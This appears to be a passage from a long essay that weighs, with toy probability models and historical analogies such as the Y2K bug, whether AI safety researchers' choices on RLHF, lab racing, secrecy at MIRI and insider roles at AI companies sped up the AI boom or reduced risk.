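Ngo reports in a footnote that Beth Barnes, a researcher who measures the capabilities of AI models, thought the result was probably overfit because OpenAI had trained the model against the raters. A model can learn its raters' tastes, and their preference then exaggerates how much better the public would find it. Ngo considers this plausible but says it doesn't change his point much.

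A more serious difficulty is that Christiano's claim compares RLHF with supervised learning, but the model InstructGPT beat may have had no supervised training. When Ngo quotes OpenAI's sentence, he adds a note that the larger model had also been through supervised training, but OpenAI's own words call it simply GPT-3. If it was the ordinary GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, the result shows that a little instruction training beats none, which is compatible with supervised learning achieving most of what RLHF does. Ngo's quotation from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has the same limitation. Hassabis said that RLHF was necessary for a real chatbot because the "raw networks were not that compelling to talk to", but a raw network has had no supervised training on dialogue either.

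Ngo's other example is closer to the right comparison. According to Ngo, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had no RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". This suggests that ChatGPT would have been less pleasant to use with supervised training alone. But Sydney was one system, it differed from ChatGPT in other ways, and people were fascinated by it despite its unhinged answers. Comparing models can't show whether a stranger and ruder ChatGPT would have attracted less investment, because that depends on how the public and investors would have reacted.

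Christiano and Ngo therefore disagree about the probability that supervised learning would not have been enough to set off the boom, and about how long someone else would have taken to develop RLHF. Multiplying the probability by the delay gives a rough estimate of how much the safety researchers sped up the boom. If the probability is 20% and the delay is six months, the researchers brought the boom forward by 1.2 months on average. If the probability is 60% and the delay is two years, the average is 14.4 months, and the record doesn't rule out either estimate.

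It is easier to discuss whether the work was prudent. A commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI's strategy, had praised one of its early papers on RLHF. Another commenter clarified that Yudkowsky meant a follow-up paper on summarising text, and liked it mainly because the researchers had foreseen that the method would break down if pushed too hard and had measured how far it could go. Ngo wrote that the news moved him a little from thinking the work "went badly in a predictable way" towards thinking it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

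### When the replacements reason alike

Ngo doesn't clearly remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but expects they reasoned that someone else would do it if they didn't. This appeal to replaceability is reasonable when the replacement is a stranger whose plans don't depend on yours. But Ngo objects that the likely replacements were other people who worried about AI and were telling themselves the same thing.

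The history partly supports his objection. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, credits Irving's move from OpenAI with tipping DeepMind towards large language models. Irving knew that OpenAI had built models more than ten times larger than the one it had released, and he told his new colleagues they had better catch up. He then started DeepMind's first large language model with Jack Rae and led its work on an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow. Anthropic, the third laboratory, came from a group that left OpenAI under Amodei, who had led the scaling of GPT-3. So OpenAI could point to two rivals that would have done the work anyway, but its former staff had helped make them rivals.

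Suppose three laboratories can each build a chatbot, and any one of them is enough to start a boom. If one drops out, the other two start it anyway, so each laboratory's marginal effect is zero. If all three drop out, there's no boom. The marginal effects therefore add up to zero, even though the laboratories together caused the boom.

The Shapley value, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing the product of joint action, avoids this contradiction. It is calculated as if the laboratories joined one at a time. Each laboratory's share is what it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order. Three laboratories can join in six orders. The first to join adds the whole boom and the others add nothing. Each laboratory comes first in two of the six orders, so its share is one third.

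Real laboratories finish at different times, which changes the shares. In an invented example, laboratory A is ready now, B in 8 months, C in 14 months, and an outsider with no concern for safety in 36 months. These figures show how much the two ways of counting can differ.

| Who drops out | Delay if only that laboratory drops out | Shapley share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 months | 18.3 months |
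| B | 0 | 10.3 months |
| C | 0 | 7.3 months |
| All three | 36 months | 36 months |

Any of the three could have provided the first 22 months of the speed-up, from month 36 to month 14, so they share the credit for those months equally. Only A or B could have provided the next six, and A alone provided the last eight.

The Shapley value divides responsibility, but it doesn't predict what will happen if A stops. If B and C will carry on regardless, A's stopping causes a delay of 8 months, not 18 or 36. What A should do depends on whether its choice affects theirs. Suppose there's a one in four chance that A's refusal, or the argument behind it, would lead both of the others to refuse, and that otherwise neither would. The expected delay is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 36 = 15 months, nearly twice the 8 months A would estimate if it assumed its rivals' choices were fixed.

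Ngo recommends that people assume they are choosing for a much wider group than themselves, because they set norms, others copy them, and people who reason alike tend to reach the same decision. He considers underestimating one's influence the more dangerous error, because people who make it are careless when their actions matter most. Someone who followed this rule would be much less likely to join a harmful organisation in order to reduce its harm. Ngo admits that the rule is blunt and that people who follow it will sometimes miss real opportunities. It also fits Christiano or Amodei, whose arguments others repeated, better than a new graduate whose refusal of a job nobody would notice.

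The outsider's date matters at least as much as the rule. If the outsider in the table would have been ready in 10 months instead of 36, even a perfectly coordinated refusal by all three laboratories would have gained only 10 months. Karen Hao argues in her book *Empire of AI* that the race could only have started at OpenAI, with its particular mix of billionaire money, ideology and Altman's drive. That implies that an outsider would have been ready very late. Ngo rejects her claim because he thinks it ignores Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, which would eventually have brought large language models within many people's reach. One of his critics similarly argues that Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Nvidia and university researchers would all have kept working if everyone worried about AI had stayed away.

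In one real case of a laboratory holding back, Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom by at most the time between when Claude could have launched and when ChatGPT did. The replaceability argument predicts this result when one laboratory holds back without persuading others to do the same.

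### The charge of pessimization

Ngo argues more broadly that the alignment community meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities but mostly did the reverse. He calls this pessimization, the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He is confident that people who regularly do this shouldn't have great power, but he isn't confident that faster AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't think he can reliably do the kind of reasoning needed to establish that.

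The charge of achieving "the opposite" still needs a counterfactual, and commenters under *What just happened?* argued about which one to use. One said that pessimizing a goal should mean leaving it worse off than if the community had done nothing, and that by this standard the community had succeeded. Another compared the community with a version of itself that had refused all capabilities work. He thought most of the people at Anthropic would then have worked on alignment, instead of 90% of them working on capabilities.

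Both can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the community's actual conduct produced 100 units of capabilities progress and 4 of alignment progress. Without the community there would have been 80 and 1, and with a community that did only safety work, 85 and 6. Alignment progress per 100 units of capabilities progress is then 4.0 in the actual world, 1.25 without the community and 7.1 in the safety-only world. The community's actual conduct led to a better ratio than if it hadn't existed, but a much worse one than if it had done only safety work.

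Critics of Ngo have denied that the safety-only world was possible. If capabilities were always going to be easier to advance than safety, especially while AI was weak, perhaps no feasible plan would have had a much better ratio of safety to capabilities progress, in which case the poor result isn't evidence of a mistake.

This reply is stronger about alignment than about capabilities, because doing less capabilities work required no scientific breakthrough. If the community had held back and capabilities had reached only 85, with alignment still at 4, the ratio would have risen to 4.7. But if outsiders had done 12 of the missing 15 units, capabilities would have reached 97 and the ratio would have been 4.1, hardly better than before. So the claim that no better plan existed also depends on replaceability.

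Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, asked Ngo for an account of the benefits. Marks agreed that he would have made many of Christiano's choices, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had assumed, without argument, that the benefits were near zero. Marks wrote that today's systems could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, and that many of them reason in text that people can read and monitor. He thought both facts were partly due to the decision to build AI from language models. Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck. He declined to do the full accounting because it would require counterfactuals that he doesn't think anyone can reliably evaluate.

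If the accounting is impossible, as Ngo believes, he can't use it to show that the community did net harm, nor can Marks use it to show net good. Ngo proposed a norm of treating appeals to counterfactuals that are very hard to check as rationalization, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by publicly criticising an employer. A commenter replied that reasoning about counterfactuals is hard but he saw no great alternative, and that he preferred people doing their honest best at it to a community that restricts which arguments members may use. Ngo's norm would put the burden on only one side, even though the claim that ChatGPT would have come much later without safety researchers is also a counterfactual that's very hard to check.

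People can at least apply replaceability evenly to good and bad effects. One commenter called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to treat the good effects of one's work as counterfactual and the bad effects as inevitable. RLHF made chatbots more obedient and easier to sell. If other companies would soon have developed it for the money, the safety researchers deserve little blame for the boom and little credit for the better-behaved chatbots. Another commenter used this argument against commercially useful safety work in general, saying that companies will fix the problems their customers notice with or without safety researchers' help. By this reasoning, researchers have the strongest claim to credit for work that a company with no special concern about AI had little reason to do, such as Christiano's founding of ARC Evals, a group that measures dangerous capabilities.

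Anthropic is the hardest case to settle. Its defenders say that it has done more good alignment work than whichever company would otherwise have been in its place, and that the world now has a leading AI company whose heads are worried about AI takeover and would probably support a pause. How strong this argument is depends on when the comparison starts. In 2021, when Amodei's group founded Anthropic, OpenAI and GPT-3 already existed and a race was likely, so adding a more careful competitor looks like a gain. Ngo starts earlier. He argues that Amodei's racing for OpenAI did a lot to create the problem he now claims to be solving by racing for Anthropic. A comparison that starts in 2018 would count the effects of his work at both companies.

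Ngo also doubts that the promised support for a pause will come. He expects Anthropic's leaders to avoid sacrificing much for one, reasoning that because they are so altruistic, the world would suffer if their company lost ground. Another critic, generally less sweeping than Ngo, described Anthropic's founding as a bet that its future good actions will outweigh the harm it has already done to alignment at each level of capability. He thinks most of the benefit depends on decisions Anthropic has yet to make.

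## Harms that did not happen and records that stay closed

People who argue about Anthropic can at least look at the company and its models. A bet that prevents a harm leaves little evidence, because success means that nothing happens, and confidentiality can hide the evidence that remains.

### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose a government pays for a safety measure, and its backers claim it cuts the yearly risk of some disaster from 2% to 1%. Critics think it does nothing. Five years pass without a disaster. The chance of that is 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 if the measure works and 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904 if it doesn't, so the Bayes factor is only 0.951 / 0.904 ≈ 1.05 in the backers' favour. Someone who started out at 50% should now think there's about a 51% chance the measure works.

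Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.98, or about 1.01. A factor of 20, which would take an undecided person to about 95%, requires

ln 20 / ln(0.99 / 0.98) ≈ 295

quiet years in a row. The backers probably wouldn't get them even if they were right, since a yearly risk of 1% leaves only about a 5% chance of 295 years without a disaster. A single disaster, which is twice as likely if the measure is useless, would cancel the evidence from 68 quiet years.

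The measure prevents a disaster in only about 5 of every 100 five-year periods. It is still prudent if the disaster would cost more than about 21 times what the measure costs over five years.

Evidence builds up much faster when many places face the same risk. If 100 factories adopt the measure and their risks are independent, three years give 300 factory-years of experience, and factories that refuse it provide a comparison.

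### The year-2000 bug

The year-2000 computer bug allowed a comparison of this kind. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail or produce wrong results. Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on repairs, about $100 billion of it in the United States, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain*. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Minor glitches included a $91,000 late fee on a New York man's video rental.

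The Australian economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that everyone claimed victory after the date change. People who had dismissed the threat said they had been right, and people who had supported the repairs said the repairs had worked. The absence of major failures in countries that had made the repairs couldn't settle the dispute, because both sides had expected it.

But some countries, including Italy and Paraguay, had spent far less. In September 1999 a US Senate committee warned of possible breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing nations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Governments advised travellers to avoid Italy and Russia, and withdrew non-essential embassy staff. Italy and Paraguay then seemed to come through about as well as the United States. Even people who had run the repair programmes found this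 hard to explain. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international group that coordinated the work, said in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* that the question was "plaguing all of us" and that she had expected some significant failures.

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), Quiggin concluded that most of the spending was, in retrospect, unproductive "or, at least, misdirected". *An echo of Y2K* (2009), a post on a blog to which he contributes, reports that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and that none had serious problems. This evidence was available before 1 January 2000, so it bears on whether the spending was prudent as well as on whether it was useful. But it is a limited test, because a new financial year mostly affects accounting software,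 not systems that run on calendar dates.

Robin Guenier, who had campaigned for Y2K repairs in Britain, defended the spending in *Y2K aftermath* (2000) by comparing it to fire insurance. He said that the real risk had always been ordinary failures in business systems, and that many had occurred but stayed small because thousands of people had worked to contain them. In his headline, he called companies that skipped the work "plain lucky". Robert Bennett, chairman of the Senate's Y2K committee, said that problems in other countries were underreported because people were embarrassed to discuss them, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

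The insurance argument is right that a homeowner whose house doesn't burn down hasn't wasted the premium. But if the neighbours had no insurance and none of their houses burned down either, the risk was probably lower than the insurer claimed. Bennett's explanation is harder to assess. An organization might hide a faulty payroll out of embarrassment, but it could hardly hide the breakdowns in power or trade that his committee had feared.

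The quality of the data is a bigger problem. Before 2000, the committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* complained that industries were reporting on their own readiness, which it likened to letting students grade their own tests. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and gave as one possible reason that it had been hard to learn how prepared other countries were and how much they depended on computers. Italy may therefore have been better prepared than it looked, or less exposed. It may also have benefited from other countries' repairs. An Italian firm that installed an updated program from an American supplier got the supplier's repair work almost free. If this happened often, the comparison shows that Italy could safely spend little while others spent a lot, but it is much weaker evidence of what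 would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

These replies make a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a supporter of the repairs had put the chance of a serious breakdown in at least one of the named countries at 80%, and a sceptic had put it at 10%. No breakdown occurred, so the Bayes factor is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 in the sceptic's favour, as much evidence as 148 quiet years would provide in the first example. If the supporter had allowed for shared repairs and bad data and said 40%, the factor would be only 1.5. The Senate committee's warning suggests that many supporters were closer to 80%, and few of them predicted the result that they can now explain.

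Hardly anyone made the comparison, though it was possible. According to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*, the committee's final report avoided any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent, and no government, private or academic agency has looked into the bug since. Quiggin's article is at least one scholarly exception. Slate attributes the neglect to embarrassment among people who had worried about the bug and wanted to distance themselves from it. They had reason to expect that an inquiry would hurt them, since outcome bias makes worrying about a danger that never arrived look foolish.

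### When the harm would have killed the observers

The worst outcomes that people fear from AI raise a further difficulty, because no one would be left to record them. In their 2010 paper *Anthropic Shadow*, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this problem for natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose risks scientists estimate from how often they happened in the past. ("Anthropic" here means "concerning observers", not the AI company.) They argued that because people can only look back on a past that allowed them to exist, the record contains too few of the catastrophes that would have prevented their existence, and estimates based on it are too low.

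They illustrated this with a simple model. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the probability that observers exist afterwards if it does. Among the possible histories that contain observers at the end, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. Observers who treated 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q falls towards zero, the record contains almost no catastrophes, whatever P is.

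If this reasoning holds for the safety measure, and the disaster would kill everyone, then survivors are certain to have seen five quiet years whether or not the measure works. The Bayes factor falls from 1.05 to exactly 1, and 295 quiet years would provide no more evidence than five.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this argument. He accepts that people could never find in their own past an event that wiped out all life, but he denies that this biases estimates of risk in the way that studying only surviving companies biases estimates of business failure. An example that is not from his paper helps show why someone might agree. A man knows that a six-chamber revolver holds either one bullet or five. He spins the cylinder, fires at himself and survives. He could never have observed the other result, but survival was five times as likely with one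 bullet as with five, so he should take it into account when judging the risk of firing again.

The disagreement is about whether people should treat their own existence as given before they weigh the evidence, or as part of the evidence. This is hard to settle for asteroids that struck long before humans existed, because nobody was alive beforehand to wonder whether they would survive. It is easier for AI since 2015. Anyone who was alive then and is now judging that year's bets is in the position of the man with the revolver, and can count the decade without catastrophe as ordinary evidence.

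Accepting the shadow argument would make little difference anyway. In the earlier comparison, the quiet decade favored the critic by a Bayes factor of 1.36. That factor would fall to about 1.18 if half of all sudden jumps in AI would have killed everyone, and to 1 if all of them would have.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI's secrecy policy involved both an averted harm and a closed record. Soares gave several reasons for it in 2018, most of which had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry and thought it would progress faster if its researchers didn't have to explain themselves to a wide audience. It also doubted that outsiders would gain much from its half-formed ideas. Soares compared these to Michael Faraday's journals, which were far less useful to most scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later used to summarize the subject.

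Other reasons for the policy concerned the effect of fear on research. MIRI's staff knew that work on understanding intelligence might help others build more powerful AI, and Soares reported that many of them flinched from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to think through. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and assess its danger only before publishing it. Soares thought this was useful even when the fear turned out to be silly. The policy could therefore have helped the staff do research without averting any harm.

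Soares was openly unsure whether publishing MIRI's results would be dangerous, and compared them to two existing tools. Interval arithmetic computes with lower and upper bounds, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and he thought MIRI should publish its results widely if they were like that. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though a programmer can write software that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which kind of result MIRI would get, and concluded that it should delay publication, perhaps for a very long time.

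To know whether MIRI averted a harm by withholding ideas, we would need to know what the ideas were, whether they were dangerous, and whether they would have spread to people who could use them. MIRI knows what it withheld but may not know whether it was dangerous, since Soares expected that to take years to become clear. Nobody can observe whether the ideas would have spread, although the time outsiders take to rediscover an idea gives some indication. Physicists who kept quiet about nuclear fission before the atomic bomb faced the same unknowns, but a working bomb eventually showed that their ideas were dangerous.

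A researcher on a team that worked with Soares under similar restrictions later roughly estimated the risk the team had guarded against. The team had worried that a way of thinking, rather than any single result, would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI. He guessed there was a 15% chance that this mindset was useful for building AI. If it was, he put the chance of its spreading at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if its members talked to many people without publishing. By these figures, the chance of harm was about 2% with care and 7.5% without, so care reduced it by about five percentage points. He had earlier put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would triple the benefit of care. He admitted that it's hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such matters, and came to think the team had lacked enough evidence for its fear and should have shared more.

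Soares replied that he had never been confident that any of his ideas worked. He only thought there was some chance that he might have ideas that could speed up AI if he tried. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it makes the caution nearly impossible to test. If an idea later proved useless, he could say that he had been guarding against the chance that it would work.

The policy's drawbacks were easier to see. Soares acknowledged that it would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems, and called this "a real cost". The researcher who gave the estimates had wanted his project to become less private as it developed, because he needed feedback on its ideas. Another critic complained that outsiders didn't know what MIRI had tried or why it had failed, so they couldn't check its conclusions or avoid repeating its mistakes, a drawback that exists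 whether or not the secrets were dangerous.

Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer who compares AI safety charities each year, had donated to MIRI for many years. In the *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks declined to donate again because of the lack of disclosure, and also noted that MIRI already had a large budget and reserves. A researcher whose work MIRI funded answered this kind of criticism by saying that donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone, and that keeping other work private needn't disqualify it. Donors can apply that rule, but it gives no credit for secret work, which could include MIRI's most consequential results if its nondisclosure policy worked as intended.

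The alternative was to trust MIRI's account of itself. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described the year as "great" and said that research had "continued apace". Donors could check some of what it reported, such as the hiring of Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, but not the undisclosed research. The Senate committee's remark about students who grade their own tests applies here too, though MIRI later judged itself harshly. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. Few charities write this about their central project, and it is some evidence that MIRI's earlier optimism was sincere.

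The failure doesn't show whether the secrecy was wise. Research can fail to make AI safe and still contain ideas that would make it more powerful. Secrecy may also have contributed to the failure by cutting researchers off from criticism, or the problem may have been too hard. MIRI later turned to policy partly because it thought technical work on alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time. Most of the data Clark hoped the secrecy policy would generate is still inside MIRI.

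### Contracts, boards and press offices

Confidentiality can also limit the evidence about insider bets. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, by Kelsey Piper for Vox in May 2024, reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed were forbidden to mention that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to give up shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said that it would not take back earned equity and would release most former employees from the promise.

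Before that, outsiders could easily misread the silence of people who had left. Suppose that employees who leave satisfied never criticise the company, and that half of those who leave troubled would do so if they were free to. A former employee's silence is then twice as likely if they left satisfied as if they left troubled. If an agreement cuts the share of troubled leavers who speak from 50% to 5%, silence is only 1.05 times as likely, so it is almost no evidence that someone left satisfied. Outsiders who didn't know about the agreements would have used a ratio of 2 when the correct one was 1.05.

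People who stay at a company also keep quiet without any special contract. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says he can't find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and that he and most other alignment researchers at the company did no better. He thinks the worst problems arise when outsiders trust a company because they don't know that its staff would never criticise it.

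A commenter on Ngo's essay, who had worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018, said the team monitored all outside communication and aimed for either positive attention or none. It guided researchers to answer questions about existential risk by calling such talk alarmism, saying that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and turning the conversation to health or climate. According to the commenter, middle layers of the organisation resisted discussing the risk, and it took months of internal effort before the company stopped discouraging staff from acknowledging it. The commenter still felt too bound by the training to say more about the company's distrust of other laboratories.

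This account supports critics who say that companies shaped what safety-minded staff could say in public. It also describes a success for the insider bet, since people inside changed a policy that outsiders probably didn't know existed. The success became public only because a former employee mentioned it in a comment years later, and there may be others that nobody has mentioned.

Boards disclose even less. Directors owe their company confidentiality, and lawyers' advice to a company is generally privileged, so outsiders can't demand to see it. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from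 concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Two months later Helen Toner, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

If Toner is right, a board seat gave safety-minded people much less influence than Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2017. But she was defending her own decision, OpenAI had an interest in the opposite account, and the documents that could show who is right remain mostly closed. Musk's lawsuit has made some of them public. In October 2025 his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath, and Sutskever described a 52-page memo critical of Altman that he had written for the independent directors. But lawyers ask about what matters to their case, and Musk's case did not depend on whether safety-minded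 directors had made AI safer.

Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep research private. Marks wrote in the same discussion that he now publishes less of his work at Anthropic than before. Some of it is too mundane to write up, and some would reveal how the company trains its models. Some would also make rival models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who wanted to win the commercial race or feared speeding up competitors. When a laboratory hasn't published a safety result, outsiders can't tell which of these reasons applied, or whether the result exists.

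### Credit for steps not taken

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, argued in his reply to Ngo that people who hold back get roughly "zero credit for steps not taken", while people who push ahead gain money and fame. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to write down their thinking, and how software built around a model could make it more useful. The members saw these as easy ways to make AI more capable, so they wrote nothing about them and continued with theory. Kulveit thinks the group would probably have grown and become better known if it had pursued the ideas. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money, though he says its funding has improved since 2026.

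The group's silence probably averted little, because other researchers had already published work in 2022 on getting models to reason step by step. Someone who had earlier urged EleutherAI, an open research collective, not to publicise that technique said in the same discussion that it was unclear whether this had made any difference, and that he wasn't sure he would do it again. But Kulveit's point about incentives holds whether or not a particular act of restraint worked. A group that gives something up by holding back and gets nothing in return will find it hard to keep doing so.

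Kulveit applied the same argument to Kokotajlo, whom Ngo had praised for his integrity. Kokotajlo became known by joining OpenAI, leaving it and warning the public. Kulveit argued that a wiser Kokotajlo who had refused to join would have struggled to get noticed. Another commenter observed that outsiders usually can't distinguish people who turned down jobs at AI companies from people who could never have got one.

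Ngo replied that communities that credit people for steps not taken will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay smaller. It is hard to know whom to credit, because, as one commenter put it, "anyone can claim to have not done stuff". That commenter thought it more practical to penalise people for harmful things they did. Another proposed that people who withhold an idea publish a hash of it, then reveal the idea once someone else has published it. A hash is a short code computed from a text that doesn't reveal the text but lets its author prove later that it existed. Others objected that having an idea is a small part of making it work, and that a convincing record would take a lot of writing, perhaps experiments, for something the author doesn't intend to use.

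Marks wrote that the impact of doing something is easier to observe than the impact of not doing it, so people who look back at their own impact will tend to favour action, especially action that gives them more power to act. This bias favours racing and insider bets over secrecy bets, because backers of racing and insider bets can point to models, staff and meetings.

The evidence for even well-known cases of restraint can be thin. One commenter thought that if Anthropic did hold back its chatbot before ChatGPT came out, the decision was among the most consequential in the history of AI safety. He had heard about it from several people and had seen Amodei say so in an interview, but wanted confirmation from someone with less of a stake.

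Ngo himself misjudged a case of this kind. He had contrasted outsiders who kept dangerous ideas quiet with Amodei, who, he wrote, had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper. That 2020 paper showed that language models improve predictably with size, training data and computing power, and Ngo thinks it did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible. A reader then pointed to evidence that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. Another said that a well-placed source had told them some years earlier that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo said he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as team leader and senior author. He retracted the charge, although he still found it odd that a paper would appear against its team leader's wishes and suspected that the source had been too kind to Amodei.

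The delay alone justified the retraction, since six months is a real setback for researchers who want credit for a discovery. The claim that Amodei opposed publication is weaker because it comes second-hand from an unnamed source. It's also unclear who at OpenAI ordered the delay and whether they did so for safety or for commercial advantage. Ngo's original inference was natural for anyone whose only evidence was the published paper.

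## Reasons that change after the decision

OpenAI's six months of silence about the scaling-laws paper were a secrecy bet if it held the paper back for safety, but part of a race if it wanted to stay ahead of competitors. Nobody can judge a bet without knowing its aim, and the people who made the AI bets have given different aims at different times. A new aim also changes how to judge whether the bet was prudent, because it changes both the loss at stake and the chance of preventing it.

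If bettors can choose their aim after seeing the results, even a bad bet will usually seem to succeed, so apparent success is weaker evidence that the bet was good. Suppose a racing bet has five possible aims, such as beating Google, using up spare hardware, or giving safety researchers better models to study. After ten years, each aim has a 50% chance of looking achieved if the bet was good and a 30% chance if it was bad, independently of the others. If the bettor named one aim at the start and it looks achieved, the Bayes factor is 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.7 in the bet's favour. If the bettor instead waits and names any aim that looks achieved, good bets will seem to succeed 97% of the time and bad ones 83%, so the factor falls to about 1.2.

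Some changes of reason are honest, though. People sometimes revise a reason because a condition it depended on has failed, as MIRI did when it turned to policy after its research push disappointed it. They can also keep the old reason and add another. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values with people, and *What just happened?* reports Ngo's understanding that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Most large decisions have several reasons, but anyone who adds one should say whether the bet would still make sense if the original failed.

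A change of reason is most suspicious when the action stays the same, because this suggests that the old reason was never the real one. But the change can still be innocent, as when someone moves to a city for a job, loses the job and stays for the friends they made there.

The problem is harder with companies because their staff can do the same work for different reasons. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed Amodei's strategy of scaling up language models inside OpenAI and Irving supported it, although both worked on training the models with human feedback. When a company's stated reason changes, its staff may have changed their minds, or different people may be speaking for it.

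### Racing to use up the hardware

In 2015, Altman's reason for building AI early was that someone other than Google should do it first. In February 2023, he argued instead in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual arrival of AGI would be better than a sudden one, because people and governments would have time to understand it, adapt the economy and pass regulation. He added that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to come soon and then take off slowly, because an early arrival would make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang.

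Suppose the computing power a company can afford doubles every two years. If everyone stopped AI research for ten years and then discovered how to build AGI, the company could run it on 32 times as much hardware as it can afford today, and the jump in capability might be enormous. If research continued, each new system would use the hardware as it became available, so no large stock of unused hardware would build up.

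Participants in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, disagreed about whether the overhang argument supports building AGI soon. One objected that companies still had plenty of room to increase their use of computing power, so an AGI built within a few years would arrive with a large overhang. After another participant explained the argument, the objector distinguished between researchers working on AGI for ten years and researchers stopping for ten years, then building it almost at once. The argument is strong against stopping completely, but much weaker for going faster than researchers otherwise would.

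Even if hurrying slows the takeoff, the gain has to outweigh the time lost beforehand. If hurrying brings AGI forward by three years and lengthens the takeoff from one year to two, the extra year of takeoff has to be worth more than three years of preparation. It could be, since safety researchers would have much more relevant systems to study by then. Christiano (2023) gave this as a key background view in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, expecting most effective safety work to happen when researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous.

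Christiano used the overhang argument to answer the charge that RLHF had sped up AI. He argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. For a similar reason, he preferred a world in which training the first transformative system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion. If a company could raise at most $100 billion at short notice, it could increase its spending a hundredfold in the cheaper world but only tenfold in the more expensive one.

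His claim was more modest than OpenAI's. He thought these effects cancelled most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF, not that slowing was dangerous. He also guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. On that estimate, the overhang argument had only a small harm to offset, but a company trying to reach AGI years earlier would need it to offset a much larger one.

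Ngo objects that people used the argument for whichever input they wanted to speed up. Christiano applied it to investment and public understanding, and Altman to algorithms. Others in AI safety worked on getting American visas for AI researchers or considered starting a Europe-wide AI project, usually assuming that some other shortage would limit the long-run effect. But an input can only run short later if nobody speeds it up now. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always something no safety advocate has worked on yet. He also points out that Christiano's own view of takeoff, in which AI gradually contributes more to AI research, implies that early progress compounds.

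The argument also seemed to conflict with Altman's plans for hardware. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a potential overhang. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. A participant in the LessWrong discussion also asked why someone worried about an overhang would speed up chip production. They thought the 2023 argument was probably a rationalization unless there was a good answer.

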